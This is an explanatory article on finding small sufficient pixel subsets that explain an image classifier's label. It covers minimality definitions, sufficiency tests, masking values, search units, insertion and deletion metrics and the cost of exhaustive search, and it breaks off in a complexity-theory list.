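# Searching for the pixels that explain an image classification: why exact search is intractable and how it is approximated

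## What a subset explanation of an image classification is

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the picture's label. A subset explanation of that label is a small set of the picture's pixels that is enough for the classifier to return the same label when something neutral covers the rest. For example, if a photograph of a ladybug keeps the label "ladybug" with only a patch of wing case showing, that patch is a subset explanation of the label.

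People want these subsets mainly to catch classifiers that are right or wrong for odd reasons. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) extracted them from handwritten digits that a network had misread, and the few remaining strokes made it easier to see how the network had mistaken a 5 for a 6 or a 0. A classifier may also rely on the background, for instance by using grass to detect cows, and a subset made up of grass would expose that. In medicine, people want to know which part of a scan led to the label "tumour", and hospitals often cannot look inside the network because it is proprietary. Small subsets are more useful because they rule out more of the image, whereas a subset covering half the picture does little to identify the few details that mattered. Even a small subset may be hard to interpret, however, and Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary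 and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, explicitly do not claim that their explanations are more interpretable than other kinds.

### Sufficient, minimal and minimum

Write $x$ for the image and $N(x)$ for its label. Choose a set $S$ of pixels, keep those, and overwrite every other pixel with a masking value such as black or the average colour of the dataset. The result is a masked image $x_S$. If $N(x_S) = N(x)$, then $S$ is a sufficient subset. Checking this takes one model call, meaning one evaluation of the classifier on one masked image. (There are stricter tests: *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) separates sufficiency against one fixed filling from a robust version.)

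The whole image is always sufficient, so the definition also needs a criterion for smallness. Three are in use, and they are easy to confuse. A *minimum* subset has the fewest elements of all sufficient subsets. A *subset-minimal* one contains no smaller sufficient subset, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the image. A *1-minimal* one stops being sufficient when any single element is removed, but may still be sufficient when two or more are removed together.

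A toy image shows the differences. Cut a photograph into four regions, A, B, C and D, and treat each region as a unit that the search either keeps or masks whole. There are sixteen subsets, and suppose the classifier behaves like this:

| Regions kept | Label returns | Label does not return |
|---|---|---|
| None | | the fully masked image |
| One | A | B, C, D |
| Two | AD, BD | AB, AC, BC, CD |
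| Three | ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | |
| Four | ABCD | |

Eight subsets are sufficient. The minimum is A. The pair BD is subset-minimal, since B alone, D alone and the fully masked image all fail, but it is twice the size of the minimum. ABC is 1-minimal, because removing any single region leaves AB, AC or BC, and all three fail to keep the label. It is not subset-minimal, because it contains A, which is sufficient alone. A search that removes one region at a time would stop at ABC without finding A.

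A sufficiency test is *monotone* if adding pixels to a sufficient subset always leaves it sufficient. The toy classifier's test is not monotone, since A passes, AB fails and ABC passes again, and this is why ABC can be 1-minimal without being subset-minimal. Under a monotone test, 1-minimal and subset-minimal are the same thing. If $S$ contains a smaller sufficient subset, removing an element of $S$ outside that subset leaves a set that still contains it. The remaining set is therefore sufficient, so $S$ is not 1-minimal. Even under a monotone test, a subset-minimal set can be larger than the minimum, as BD is.

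Real classifiers can behave like the toy example. Kelly and Chockler give an example using ResNet50, a standard image network, and a photograph of a ladybug. A small set of the photograph's pixels is sufficient for the label "ladybug". Adding a few more of its pixels (10 according to their caption, 20 according to their text) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. When the whole photograph is restored, the label is "ladybug" again.

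The idea of 1-minimality comes from software testing. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, wanted the smallest input that still crashes a program. They settled for 1-minimality because confirming true minimality by tests alone means trying every smaller subset. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applied the same definition to the predictions of neural models.

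"Minimal" in an abstract usually does not mean "the smallest possible", and a method's output may not meet even the paper's own definition. Carter and colleagues first ask for a subset of minimal cardinality, which is the minimum. Their formal criteria then require subset-minimality, but they prove only that no single feature can be removed from their algorithm's output, which is 1-minimality. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as a subset-minimal sufficient set, but acknowledge that their tool, ReX, returns sufficient sets that might not be minimal.

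In one degenerate case, the fully masked image already gets the original label, so the empty set is a sufficient explanation. Carter and colleagues treat such a label as a default decision, for which it is hard to say what in the image was responsible.

### Rankings and subsets

Most explanation tools return a *saliency map* rather than a subset of pixels. The map scores every pixel by its importance to the classification and is usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), for example, makes many copies of the picture, each with a different random mask, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then scores a pixel by the average class score over the copies in which that pixel was visible.

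A subset explanation can be tested with a single model call, by masking all the other pixels and checking whether the classifier still returns the same label. No single call could prove a ranking wrong, because a ranking has no cut-off. It places the wing case above the leaf without showing whether the wing case alone is enough for the label.

A ranking can be turned into a subset by starting from a fully masked image, adding pixels from the top of the ranking down, and stopping as soon as the label returns. ReX ends with this step, and Carter and colleagues apply it to the rankings of rival methods to make them comparable with their own. The resulting subset is sufficient by construction, but its size depends entirely on the ranking. In the toy image, a ranking that starts with A yields A, while the order B, A, C, D yields ABC. The order D, C, B, A yields BCD, which is not even 1-minimal,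 because BD still passes after C is removed.

A ranking that looks fine as a heat map can do poorly when converted into a subset. Carter and colleagues, whose method also works on text, tested rival methods on beer reviews. They first gave each rival the same number of words as their own subsets used, and the top-ranked words often fell well short of sufficiency. When they let each rival add words until the model's original decision was restored, the rationales became much longer.

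Rankings and subsets also differ when an image contains several objects of the same class. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares the two on such images. A ranking by sensitivity highlights every visible instance, because each one influences the output. If one instance is enough for the label, a sufficient subset does not need to include the others. The ranking is therefore better for finding everything that contributed to the label, and the subset for finding what would have been enough.

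The tools also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. A *black-box* method uses only inputs and outputs. A *white-box* method uses the network's internal layers, as Grad-CAM does when it builds a heat map from the last convolutional layer in one backward pass. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues add "grey-box" for methods that need the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, but no other internal information. White-box rankings are much quicker to compute. Testing a subset always requires only inputs and outputs, so anyone who can submit images to a proprietary classifier can check a claimed explanation, whichever method produced it.

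### Insertion and deletion curves

The usual way to grade a ranking comes from Petsiuk and colleagues. *Insertion* starts from a featureless version of the picture, restores pixels in ranked order, and plots the classifier's confidence in the original class against the fraction restored. *Deletion* starts from the full picture, removes pixels in ranked order, and plots the same confidence against the fraction removed. The score is the area under each curve (AUC). If $S_k$ is the top $k$ of $n$ pixels and $p$ is the confidence, insertion AUC is roughly the average of $p(x_{S_k})$ as $k$ runs from 0 to $n$. Deletion AUC is the same average with the top $k$ pixels masked and the rest kept. A good ranking should make confidence rise early under insertion and fall early under deletion, so a higher insertion AUC and a lower deletion AUC are better.

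On the toy image, confidence is 1 when the label returns and 0 otherwise, and straight lines join the points. The ranking A, D, B, C has an insertion AUC of 0.875 and the ranking B, A, C, D has 0.375, which matches intuition. The deletion AUC of A, D, B, C is 0.375. No ranking of these four regions can score lower, because the label survives the removal of any one of them, so the score is less mediocre than it looks for a ranking that puts the minimum first.

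Chockler, Kelly and colleagues use real images to make this objection to deletion. Their ranking for one starfish photograph scores well on insertion, with an AUC of 0.97, but poorly on deletion, with an AUC of 0.32. The ranking has four separate peaks, each of which yields its own sufficient subset, so confidence doesn't fall until deletion has disrupted all four. They conclude that a high deletion score can reflect the image and the model more than the explanation. This conclusion suits them, since several rivals beat ReX on deletion in their own tables, but the toy image gives the same result without any tool. *GRAPE* (2026) similarly explains a weak deletion score on tuberculosis images, where its method spreads evidence over a hundred prototypes per concept.

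Insertion also has a weakness, which matters more here because it affects subsets directly. A finished subset is a yes-or-no mask that doesn't rank its pixels. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which deals with video, proves that insertion AUC scores the larger of two faithful masks of this kind higher, while deletion AUC resists this effect. Insertion AUC is therefore a poor measure of a subset, though a reasonable one of a ranking. For a subset, size together with the sufficiency test is more informative. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues accordingly compute both curves on the ranking behind the explanation.

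Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The insertion and deletion curves both depend on what replaces the missing pixels, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Petsiuk and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred picture because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the metric in the same way, with blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, whereas *What Pixels Are Enough?* inserts pixels into an image filled with the channel mean. ReX's evaluation also divides each curve by the classifier's confidence in the unmasked image, which is why some of its insertion scores are above 1.

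### Where the idea came from

Three fields arrived at roughly the same object. In machine learning, it is the *sufficient input subset* of Carter and colleagues. Their test uses a score threshold instead of the label, so a subset is sufficient if the score for the class stays at or above a chosen value, such as 0.7 for their handwritten digits. They look for several non-overlapping subsets per image and stop when the remaining pixels score below the threshold.

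Subset explanations derive from the *prime implicant* in logic, a set of variable settings that forces a true-or-false function to be true and no longer does so if any setting is removed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) applied this idea to classifiers in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. In their example, a university admits or rejects applicants based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four is admitted. Work experience and grades would be enough even if the other two were "no", and no other pair is enough. Their table of all sixteen cases shows that two sets of three are also enough: work experience, first application and exam, or first application, exam and grades. Neither contains a smaller set that works, so the decision has three subset-minimal explanations, of which the pair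 is the smallest.

Switching the other features to "no" corresponds to masking with a fixed value. A prime implicant is stricter because the decision must hold whatever values the other features take. Shih and colleagues show that the two kinds of explanation coincide for monotone classifiers. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the logical approach to any model that can be written as a set of constraints, including neural networks. "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" are all names for a prime-implicant explanation (*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, 2021). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses "cardinally minimal" for the minimum.

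The philosophical source is the theory of actual causation, which defines when one particular event caused another. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) formalizes it. The simplest test, whether the effect would have happened without the cause, fails when either of two events would have been enough. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match is enough to burn it down. Neither match passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies a later version of the theory to images. In that version, the two matches together are the cause, because the forest would have survived if neither had been dropped, but not if only one had.

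Chockler, Kelly and colleagues apply this to images by treating each pixel as a variable that is either shown or masked, and the classifier returning the label as the event. The variables are independent because masking one pixel does not change its neighbours. Starting from a fully masked image, which they assume does not get the original label, they prove that a set of pixels is subset-minimal and sufficient exactly when the masking of those pixels is an actual cause of the label's absence. As with the matches, all of these pixels have to change, and no smaller group of them would be enough.

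## Choosing the test, the masking value and the units to search over

Whether a subset of pixels counts as sufficient depends on three choices made before the search: the test the subset must pass, the values that replace the hidden pixels, and the pieces of the image that the search can keep or mask. If the user doesn't make these choices, the tool uses its defaults. Two searches of the same photograph can therefore find different subsets without either being wrong, because they made different choices.

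### Which test the subset has to pass

Let $z$ be an image of the same size as $x$, and let $x_{S,z}$ be the image that takes the pixels in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) sort the existing tests into baseline, robust and probabilistic tests.

Baseline sufficiency is the test from the previous section. It fixes one $z$, such as a black image, and requires

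$$N(x_{S,z}) = N(x).$$

The answer holds for that $z$ only. A subset that passes against black may fail against grey.

Robust sufficiency requires the label for every $z$ in some set $Z$:

$$N(x_{S,z}) = N(x) \quad \text{for all } z \in Z.$$

If $Z$ contains every possible image, a subset-minimal set that passes is a prime-implicant explanation. Bassan and colleagues recommend robust tests for safety-critical systems, where a single filling that changes the label may matter. They also describe a more feasible version in which $Z$ contains only images within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. A black image usually lies far outside that distance, so this restricted test shows that small disturbances to the other pixels cannot change the label, but not that the label would stay the same without those pixels. With either choice of $Z$, checking even one subset is a hard verification problem.

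Probabilistic sufficiency allows some failures. It draws whole images $z$ from a distribution $D$, considers only those that agree with $x$ on $S$, and requires

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left[\,N(z) = N(x) \mid z_S = x_S\,\right] \ge \delta.$$

Bassan and colleagues write the bound as $1-\delta$. In practice, one estimates the probability by sampling, with one model call per draw. With 100 draws and a true probability of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.02, so a subset whose probability is close to the bound can pass on one run and fail on the next.

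The four-region toy image from the previous section shows how much the results of these tests can differ. The classifier gave the image its original label when the visible regions were A alone, AD, BD, any three regions or all four. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each region outside the subset stays masked or reappears.

| Subset kept | Label returns with the rest masked | Combinations of the other regions that keep the label | Label changes when only this subset is masked |
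|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 of 8 | no |
| D | no | 6 of 8 | no |
| AD | yes | 4 of 4 | yes |
| BD | yes | 4 of 4 | yes |
| ABC | yes | 2 of 2 | yes |

With $\delta$ at 0.75, A and D both pass the probabilistic test, even though D fails against the plain mask. If every combination has to keep the label, both fail, and AD and BD become the smallest subsets that pass. A fails because adding B to it changes the label.

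Kelly and Chockler define a multi-context explanation as a subset that passes under every filling in a given set. When the fillings are all the partial maskings of the image, as in the toy example, the test is monotone because enlarging a passing subset leaves fewer combinations to check, all of which the smaller subset has already passed. Any subset that passes also passes with everything else masked, so it must contain a subset that is minimal under the plain mask. Kelly and Chockler state this inclusion in reverse, but the toy image is a counterexample to their version because AD lies inside neither A nor BD.

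They also prove that a multi-context explanation is exactly a prime implicant, as defined in the logical tradition, if the fillings cover every value that every other pixel can take. The proof is short because the two definitions match clause by clause. The result is narrower than the paper's introduction suggests, because it doesn't cover masking with a single value, and the paper's own experiments mask with zeros. A subset found this way isn't guaranteed to produce the same classification when the other pixels take other values. If the fully masked image is the starting point, the logical counterpart of such a subset is a *contrastive* explanation, a subset-minimal set of features whose change can alter the outcome.

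The full guarantee may not be desirable for photographs. "Any content" includes a large, clear picture of another object, and few small subsets would keep their label next to that. In the ReX paper, Chockler and colleagues reject the any-content test for images because they find its results much less intuitive. Their evidence is the output on images of Anchors, a tool that uses this kind of test.

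One further variant compares scores instead of labels. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* averages the classifier's score $f$ over random fillings and calls $S$ $\epsilon$-sufficient if that average is within $\epsilon$ of the original score (*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) allows any measure of distance):

$$\left|\, f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(x_{S,z})\right] \right| \le \epsilon.$$

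A subset can pass on average even if no single filling gives a score near the original. For example, if the original score is 0.5, and half of the fillings score 1 while the other half score 0, the subset passes with $\epsilon = 0$. The paper also defines a stronger, "super-sufficient" set, whose supersets must all pass as well. This requirement would exclude A in the toy example.

### Top label or confidence threshold

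A test that checks only the top label can accept very weak evidence. With 1,000 classes, a label can rank first with a score barely above 0.001. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet50 labels with a confidence of 0.6. The small subset of pixels that is sufficient for that label scores 0.04.

The usual alternative is a threshold relative to the original score. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, blur everything outside a set of superpixels. They accept the set if the original class keeps at least 90% of its whole-image score and no smaller set inside it reaches that threshold. They took the approach from SAG (structured attention graphs), an earlier tool that runs a beam search over a 7×7 grid of patches.

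In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) object that the original class can reach such a threshold while another class scores higher. They ran SAG on ResNet50 and recorded where the original label ranked for each subset that SAG returned. At SAG's default threshold of 0.9, the original label ranked first for 94% of subsets on the ImageNet dataset, 84% on VOC and 86% on ECSSD. At a threshold of 0.01, these figures fell to 2%, 1% and 1%, and for one subset the original label ranked around 831st out of 1,000.

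The collapse at 0.01 tells us little about the thresholds people use, because a threshold that low is very easy to meet. The result at the default setting is more informative. There, between 6% and 16% of the subsets "explain" a label that the classifier would not return for them. If the scores sum to 1, this can happen only when the original confidence is about 0.56 or lower. Above that, 90% of the original score is more than half, so no other class can beat it. The problem is therefore limited to images the classifier was fairly unsure about, such as the ladybug in the previous section, which ResNet50 labels with a confidence of 0.46.

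Requiring both conditions removes the difficulty. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's tool, MultEX, always requires the top label and makes the threshold optional. A subset that passes may still look wrong to a person. In one photograph of a tennis player, a piece of the player's shorts is enough for the label "racket", with a confidence of 0.25, slightly higher than the confidence for two subsets that include part of the racket. A user would want to see this result because it reveals something about the classifier.

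### Necessary and complete subsets

Sufficiency leaves open whether the classifier needed the subset. A *necessary* subset is one whose masking changes the label while the rest of the image stays visible:

$$N(x_{\bar S}) \ne N(x),$$

where $\bar S$ is everything outside $S$. In the toy image, A is sufficient but not necessary, because the other three regions keep the label without it. AD and BD are both sufficient and necessary, which Kelly and Chockler call *complete*. A sufficient subset and a necessary one need not even overlap: A is sufficient, C and D together are necessary, and they share nothing. Kelly and Chockler prove that this cannot happen with a monotone classifier.

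*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines necessity more strictly than Kelly and Chockler do. Without the subset, the average score must fall to about what the classifier gives when random content replaces the whole image. Kelly and Chockler require only that another label overtake the original one, which may take just a small change in the scores.

Their *δ-complete* subset adds a confidence requirement to the definition. (This δ is a fraction of the original confidence and is unrelated to the probability above.) As their algorithm applies it, the subset must keep the label with at least δ times the original confidence when the rest is masked, and masking only the subset must change the label. The new label can be informative. When they mask the ladybug's complete subset, ResNet50 returns "leaf beetle", and when they mask a colobus monkey's muzzle, it returns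 "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle evidently distinguished the species, while the rest of the picture was enough to identify a monkey.

A *1-complete* subset must match the classifier's confidence on the whole image, by default to four decimal places, and not exceed it. For the washbasin, the δ-complete subset scores 0.757, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. To lower the score to 0.6, pixels must be added until the subset covers 82% of the image, although the classifier also labels the added pixels "washbasin" when given them alone.

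These stricter requirements produce much larger subsets. Across three models and three datasets, Kelly and Chockler extracted sufficient subsets from the rankings of ReX and LIME, a popular tool that scores superpixels by masking random combinations of them. The subsets averaged about 4% of the image for ReX and 14% for LIME. For 1-complete subsets, the averages were 53% and 54%. Changing the test affected subset size far more than changing the tool, and it removed nearly all of the difference between the tools. Requiring an exact match in confidence is therefore a poor choice when the goal is a small subset. Adding a moderate confidence threshold to the label test is easier to defend.

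### What to put in the hidden pixels

Classifiers learn from complete photographs, so a mostly black picture with a few visible patches is *out of distribution*, meaning that it doesn't resemble the training images. The classifier still returns a label, but it may reflect the mask more than the visible patches.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs before ResNet-50 classified them. With half of each image gone, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble a grid of black squares. The importance of the patches made little difference, as labels flipped quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was missing, the new labels were mostly unrelated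 in meaning to the old ones.

This is a concern for searches for small subsets, because they end with far more than a quarter of the image masked. They also look through a very large number of strange pictures for one that happens to receive the right label, and it may receive that label partly because of the shape of the mask. Bassan and colleagues warn that searching for the very smallest subset may make the problem worse for this reason.

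The choice of masking colour affects the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight masking colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed barely more than random selections would. This comparison measured agreement between rankings, not how often sufficient subsets fail, but it is still a good reason to repeat a search with a second masking value before trusting the first result.

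With a *vision transformer*, one can avoid filling altogether. The network cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a *token* and processes the tokens as a set, so one can delete tokens instead of painting over pixels. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer kept its original label even when large parts of the image were deleted this way, and that when the label did change, the new one was usually related. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows further examples in which transformers classify a partly deleted image correctly while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked version. These are selected pictures, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. LIME's results for the transformer also agreed perfectly across fill colours, but only because deletion uses no colour. The method works only for transformers and requires access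 to the network's forward pass, which a proprietary classifier doesn't offer.

Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on masked images. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, its predicted labels became much more stable under masking. Retraining suits a developer who can still change the model, but the retrained network is a different classifier, so it cannot be used to explain a decision that the original has already made.

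A third option is to fill the hidden areas with realistic content. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) does this with an *inpainting* model, which generates plausible content from the surroundings. The heat maps of several explanation methods highlighted the masked areas in plainly masked images, but not in the inpainted versions. The evidence is again a set of example pictures. Inpainting can also undermine a sufficiency test. If an ear is visible, the model may paint the rest of the cat, and the classifier may then return the original label because of pixels outside the subset.

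Two experiments described as masking with a constant value of zero may be different tests, because most image pipelines subtract the dataset's average colour before passing the image to the network. Setting a pixel to zero before this subtraction makes it black, while doing so afterwards makes it the average colour.

The fully masked image should be classified before the search begins. Luss and Dhurandhar (2021), in *Towards Better Model Understanding with Path-Sufficient Explanations*, point out that a classifier has to put even a blank image into some class, which is how the empty explanations mentioned in the previous section arise. In their real example with text, a classifier had labelled a newsgroup post about a relaxation device "autos", and a method that deletes words as long as the label stays the same deleted every word. Running the model once on the blank image reveals the problem,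 and another masking value may solve it.

A subset can also be nearly empty. Luss and Dhurandhar argue that this doesn't make the classifier untrustworthy, because its response to a few pixels on a blank background is little evidence of how it treats ordinary pictures. Their method returns a sequence of subsets, running from the full image down to a small subset. Each lies inside the one before, differs from it only slightly and keeps the label. Someone judging a classifier will often find the middle of the sequence easier to interpret than the end.

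### Which units to search over

Coarser units make the search much smaller. The standard input for these networks is 224×224, or 50,176 pixels, which gives $2^{50{,}176}$ possible subsets. A 7×7 grid has 49 patches and $2^{49}$ subsets, about 560 trillion. Forty superpixels have about a trillion subsets, and four regions have 16.

The smallest set of superpixels that passes the test can't be smaller than the smallest set of pixels that does, provided that the test and the masking value stay the same, because every set of superpixels is also a set of pixels. In the toy image, the minimum over the original units is A, a quarter of the image. Fusing A with B and C with D makes two units, neither of which keeps the label on its own, so the minimum becomes the whole image. Fusing A with D and B with C also makes two units, but with these boundaries the minimum is AD, half the image.

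This applies to the best subset the units allow, which a real search may not find. A search over pixels can run out of time or stop early at a poor subset, while a search over fifty larger units may get close to the best subset of those units. Larger units also leave coherent pieces of the picture visible, which probably resemble the classifier's training images more than scattered specks do.

A regular grid is the simplest division, and it doesn't depend on the picture's contents. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening object that SAG's rigid grid can miss subsets that straddle its lines. Superpixel algorithms follow visible edges instead. Rathore and Tadepalli use SLIC, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, while LIME uses quick-shift by default. Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects, can supply units that look like objects or parts of them. A vision transformer's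 tokens are natural units because one can delete them cleanly, but they also form a grid. Some searches work on *feature maps*, the grids of values that a network's filters produce internally. These searches require white-box access, and their results must be translated into pixels before anyone can apply the sufficiency test.

In tuning runs on ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection, LIME and two similar tools showed a trade-off between superpixel size and insertion and deletion scores. Size settings of roughly 40 to 80 worked well, and the experimenters chose 75 for ImageNet and 58 for COCO. Insertion and deletion scores measure the quality of rankings, so they give only indirect guidance on subset size.

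The position of the boundaries also matters. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls the segmentation crucial, because LIME identifies the relevant areas by perturbing superpixels and cannot separate pixels within one. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that automatic segmentation misleads when the image is noisy or one object partly covers another, and lets the user draw the regions by hand. Hand-drawn regions can follow a lesion or a car precisely, but they also reflect the user's idea of what matters. If the classifier relies on something the user didn't outline, the search can report it only as part of a larger background region.

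### When the segments mean nothing: brain MRI

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, tested five explanation tools on a network that detects tumours in brain scans, using about 1,250 image slices in which the network had correctly found a tumour. Where a tool returned only a heat map, they converted it into a sufficient subset. They then measured how much each explanation overlapped with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

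| Tool | Mean Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| ReX | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.16 |
| RISE | 0.10 |

LIME's default segmentation cut each slice into about 40 pieces, which were generally too large for the relevant anatomy and didn't correspond to any brain structure. Segments like these limit the Dice coefficient a search can reach. If a tumour fills a quarter of one segment, a search that picks exactly that segment scores only $2 \times 1/(1+4) = 0.4$.

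Blake and colleagues found a second fault in the same run. LIME masks a segment with its own average brightness, and brain tissue is so uniform that the masked scans differed little from one another. The low score therefore has at least two causes, which the experiment doesn't separate. Segmentation can't fully explain the poor results on these scans, because RISE doesn't segment the image and did worse. On some scans, LIME's segments happened to follow the edge of an irregular tumour, and LIME traced the tumour's shape at least partly, which the other tools failed to do. The masking value also caused problems for SHAP, which divides credit for the label among regions. Different widths of blur gave different results, some of them empty.

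The ranking of the tools deserves some caution because the team develops ReX, ran nearly everything on default settings and used one dataset. The overlap score also measures agreement with a radiologist's outline of the tumour. If a classifier relies on pixels outside the tumour, a correct explanation should include them, even though that lowers its score. This network did treat eyeballs as signs of cancer. The criticism of the segments doesn't depend on the ranking, since anyone can see the problem by drawing the segment boundaries over the scan before the search starts.

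ReX cuts the image into random rectangles and refines the promising ones instead of using fixed segments, but its rectangles also affect the shape of its results. Some of the pixel subsets it found had a straight edge through the tumour, where a rectangle had included just enough of it to restore the label. Blake and colleagues suggest treating such an edge as a hint that a better subset lies on the other side.

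### The choices side by side

| Choice | What speaks for it | Sign that it was a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | | |
| One fixed masking value | One model call per subset, easy for others to repeat | The subset fails with a second masking value |
| Any content in the hidden pixels | Strongest guarantee | The subset covers most of the image, or the check never finishes |
| Label kept with probability at least δ | Tolerates a few odd fillings | The verdict changes with the random draws |
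| Top label only | Explains the label that the classifier really returns | The subset's score is close to zero |
| Score threshold only | Excludes very weak evidence | Another label comes top |
| Sufficient and necessary | Also reveals what the classifier sees in the rest | The subset grows to half the image or more |
| **Masking value** | | |
| Constant colour | Simple and repeatable | The blank image already has the label, or masked images become "maze" or "crossword puzzle" |
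| Blur | No hard edges | The fully blurred image keeps the label, or the subset changes with the blur width |
| Inpainted content | Closest to real photographs | The generator repaints the object |
| Deleted tokens | Nothing to fill in | The classifier is not a transformer, or its forward pass is closed |
| **Units** | | |
| Pixels | Smallest attainable subset | Scattered specks, or a search that runs out of time |
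| Grid patches | Few units, independent of the picture's contents | The subset changes when the grid shifts by half a patch |
| Automatic superpixels | Follow visible edges | Segments cut across the structures that matter |
| Hand-drawn regions | Can follow an expert's knowledge | The subset always includes the large "everything else" region |
| Refined random rectangles | No segmentation needed | Straight edges run through an object |
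| Feature maps | Far fewer units than pixels | The translated pixels fail the sufficiency test |

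## Why testing every subset is out of reach

Once the test, the masking value and the units are chosen, the obvious way to find the minimum sufficient subset is to run the classifier on every masked version of the image and keep the smallest subset that passes the test. An image of $n$ units has $2^n$ masked versions. The times below assume 1,000 model calls a second.

| Units | Subsets | Time to test them all |
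|---|---|---|
| 16 regions | 65,536 | about a minute |
| 30 regions | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 regions | 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 regions | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 36,000 years |
| 50,176 pixels (224×224) | about $10^{15{,}104}$ | about $10^{15{,}094}$ years |

Faster hardware changes little, since a thousandfold increase in speed pays for only ten more regions.

A search can save work by testing subsets in order of size, starting with the blank image, then every single unit, then every pair and so on. The first subset that passes is a minimum. If five of 50 regions are enough, this takes at most 2.4 million calls, or about 40 minutes. If the minimum is ten regions, it can take 13.4 billion calls, or five months. The search quickly becomes impractical over single pixels, because testing the 1.26 billion pairs takes two weeks and testing the 21 trillion triples takes 670 years, while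 a subset covering just 1% of the image has about 500 pixels. Exhaustive search is therefore realistic for twenty or thirty coarse regions, or for somewhat more if a handful of them is enough.

### One subset hidden among ten billion

A simple counting argument shows that no search can always skip most of the subsets if it sees only whether each one passes.

Suppose an image has 50 regions, and the classifier returns the original label for the full image, for one particular set $H$ of ten regions, and for nothing else. There are

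$$\binom{50}{10} = 10{,}272{,}278{,}170$$

sets of ten regions. Even a search that knows the size of $H$ in advance learns almost nothing from a failed test, which rules out the one set it tried and gives no hint about the others. All failures look the same, so there is no better order in which to try the sets. If $H$ is equally likely to be any of them, the search needs about five billion calls on average, or two months. If the search doesn't know whether $H$ exists at all, it has to try all ten billion before it can conclude that no set of ten is enough.

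Removing one region at a time does not help here. Every removal from the full image fails, so the search stops after 50 calls and returns the full image, which is 1-minimal but five times the size of the minimum.

This classifier is unusual because $H$ passes while $H$ plus one more region fails. A monotone test rules that out, but finding the minimum can still take ten billion calls. Suppose the only sets that pass are one hidden set of ten regions and every set of 11 or more. This test is monotone, since any set larger than the hidden one has at least 11 regions. One-at-a-time removal gets from 50 regions down to 11 in 39 calls, and 11 more calls confirm that none of the remaining regions can be removed. Because the test is monotone, the result is subset-minimal. The removal would find the hidden ten only if its last 11 regions happened to include them, and the odds of that are about one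 in 930 million.

In that example the quick answer is only one region too large, and hardly anyone would spend more computation to improve it. A wider gap is easier to close. Suppose every set of 25 or more regions passes, as does every set that contains the hidden ten. Removal will normally stop at 25 regions, two and a half times the minimum. However, a random set of 24 regions contains the hidden ten about once in 5,200 tries, so a few seconds of random testing would probably find such a set, and removal would then trim it to the minimum. With pixels, random testing is hopeless even when the gap is wide. If any tenth of a 224×224 image is sufficient, and so is one hidden hundredth, a random set just under a tenth of the image contains the hidden hundredth with a probability below one in $10^{500}$.

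The counting argument holds only if the search sees nothing but pass or fail. Many classifiers also return a confidence, which may rise as the search gets closer to $H$, and someone who has the network's weights might work out $H$ without any guessing. Complexity theory largely rules out that possibility.

### What the weights would not help with

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which here means fast. Four harder classes matter for subset explanations:

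- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast. "Does this image have a sufficient subset of at most 500 pixels?" is in NP under the plain-mask test, because the subset itself is the proof.
- co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is this sufficient subset free of smaller sufficient subsets?" is one, because a smaller sufficient subset proves the "no".
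- $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the questions that would be in NP if the computer could get instant answers to NP questions. A typical one is "Is there a small subset that keeps the label under every possible filling?"
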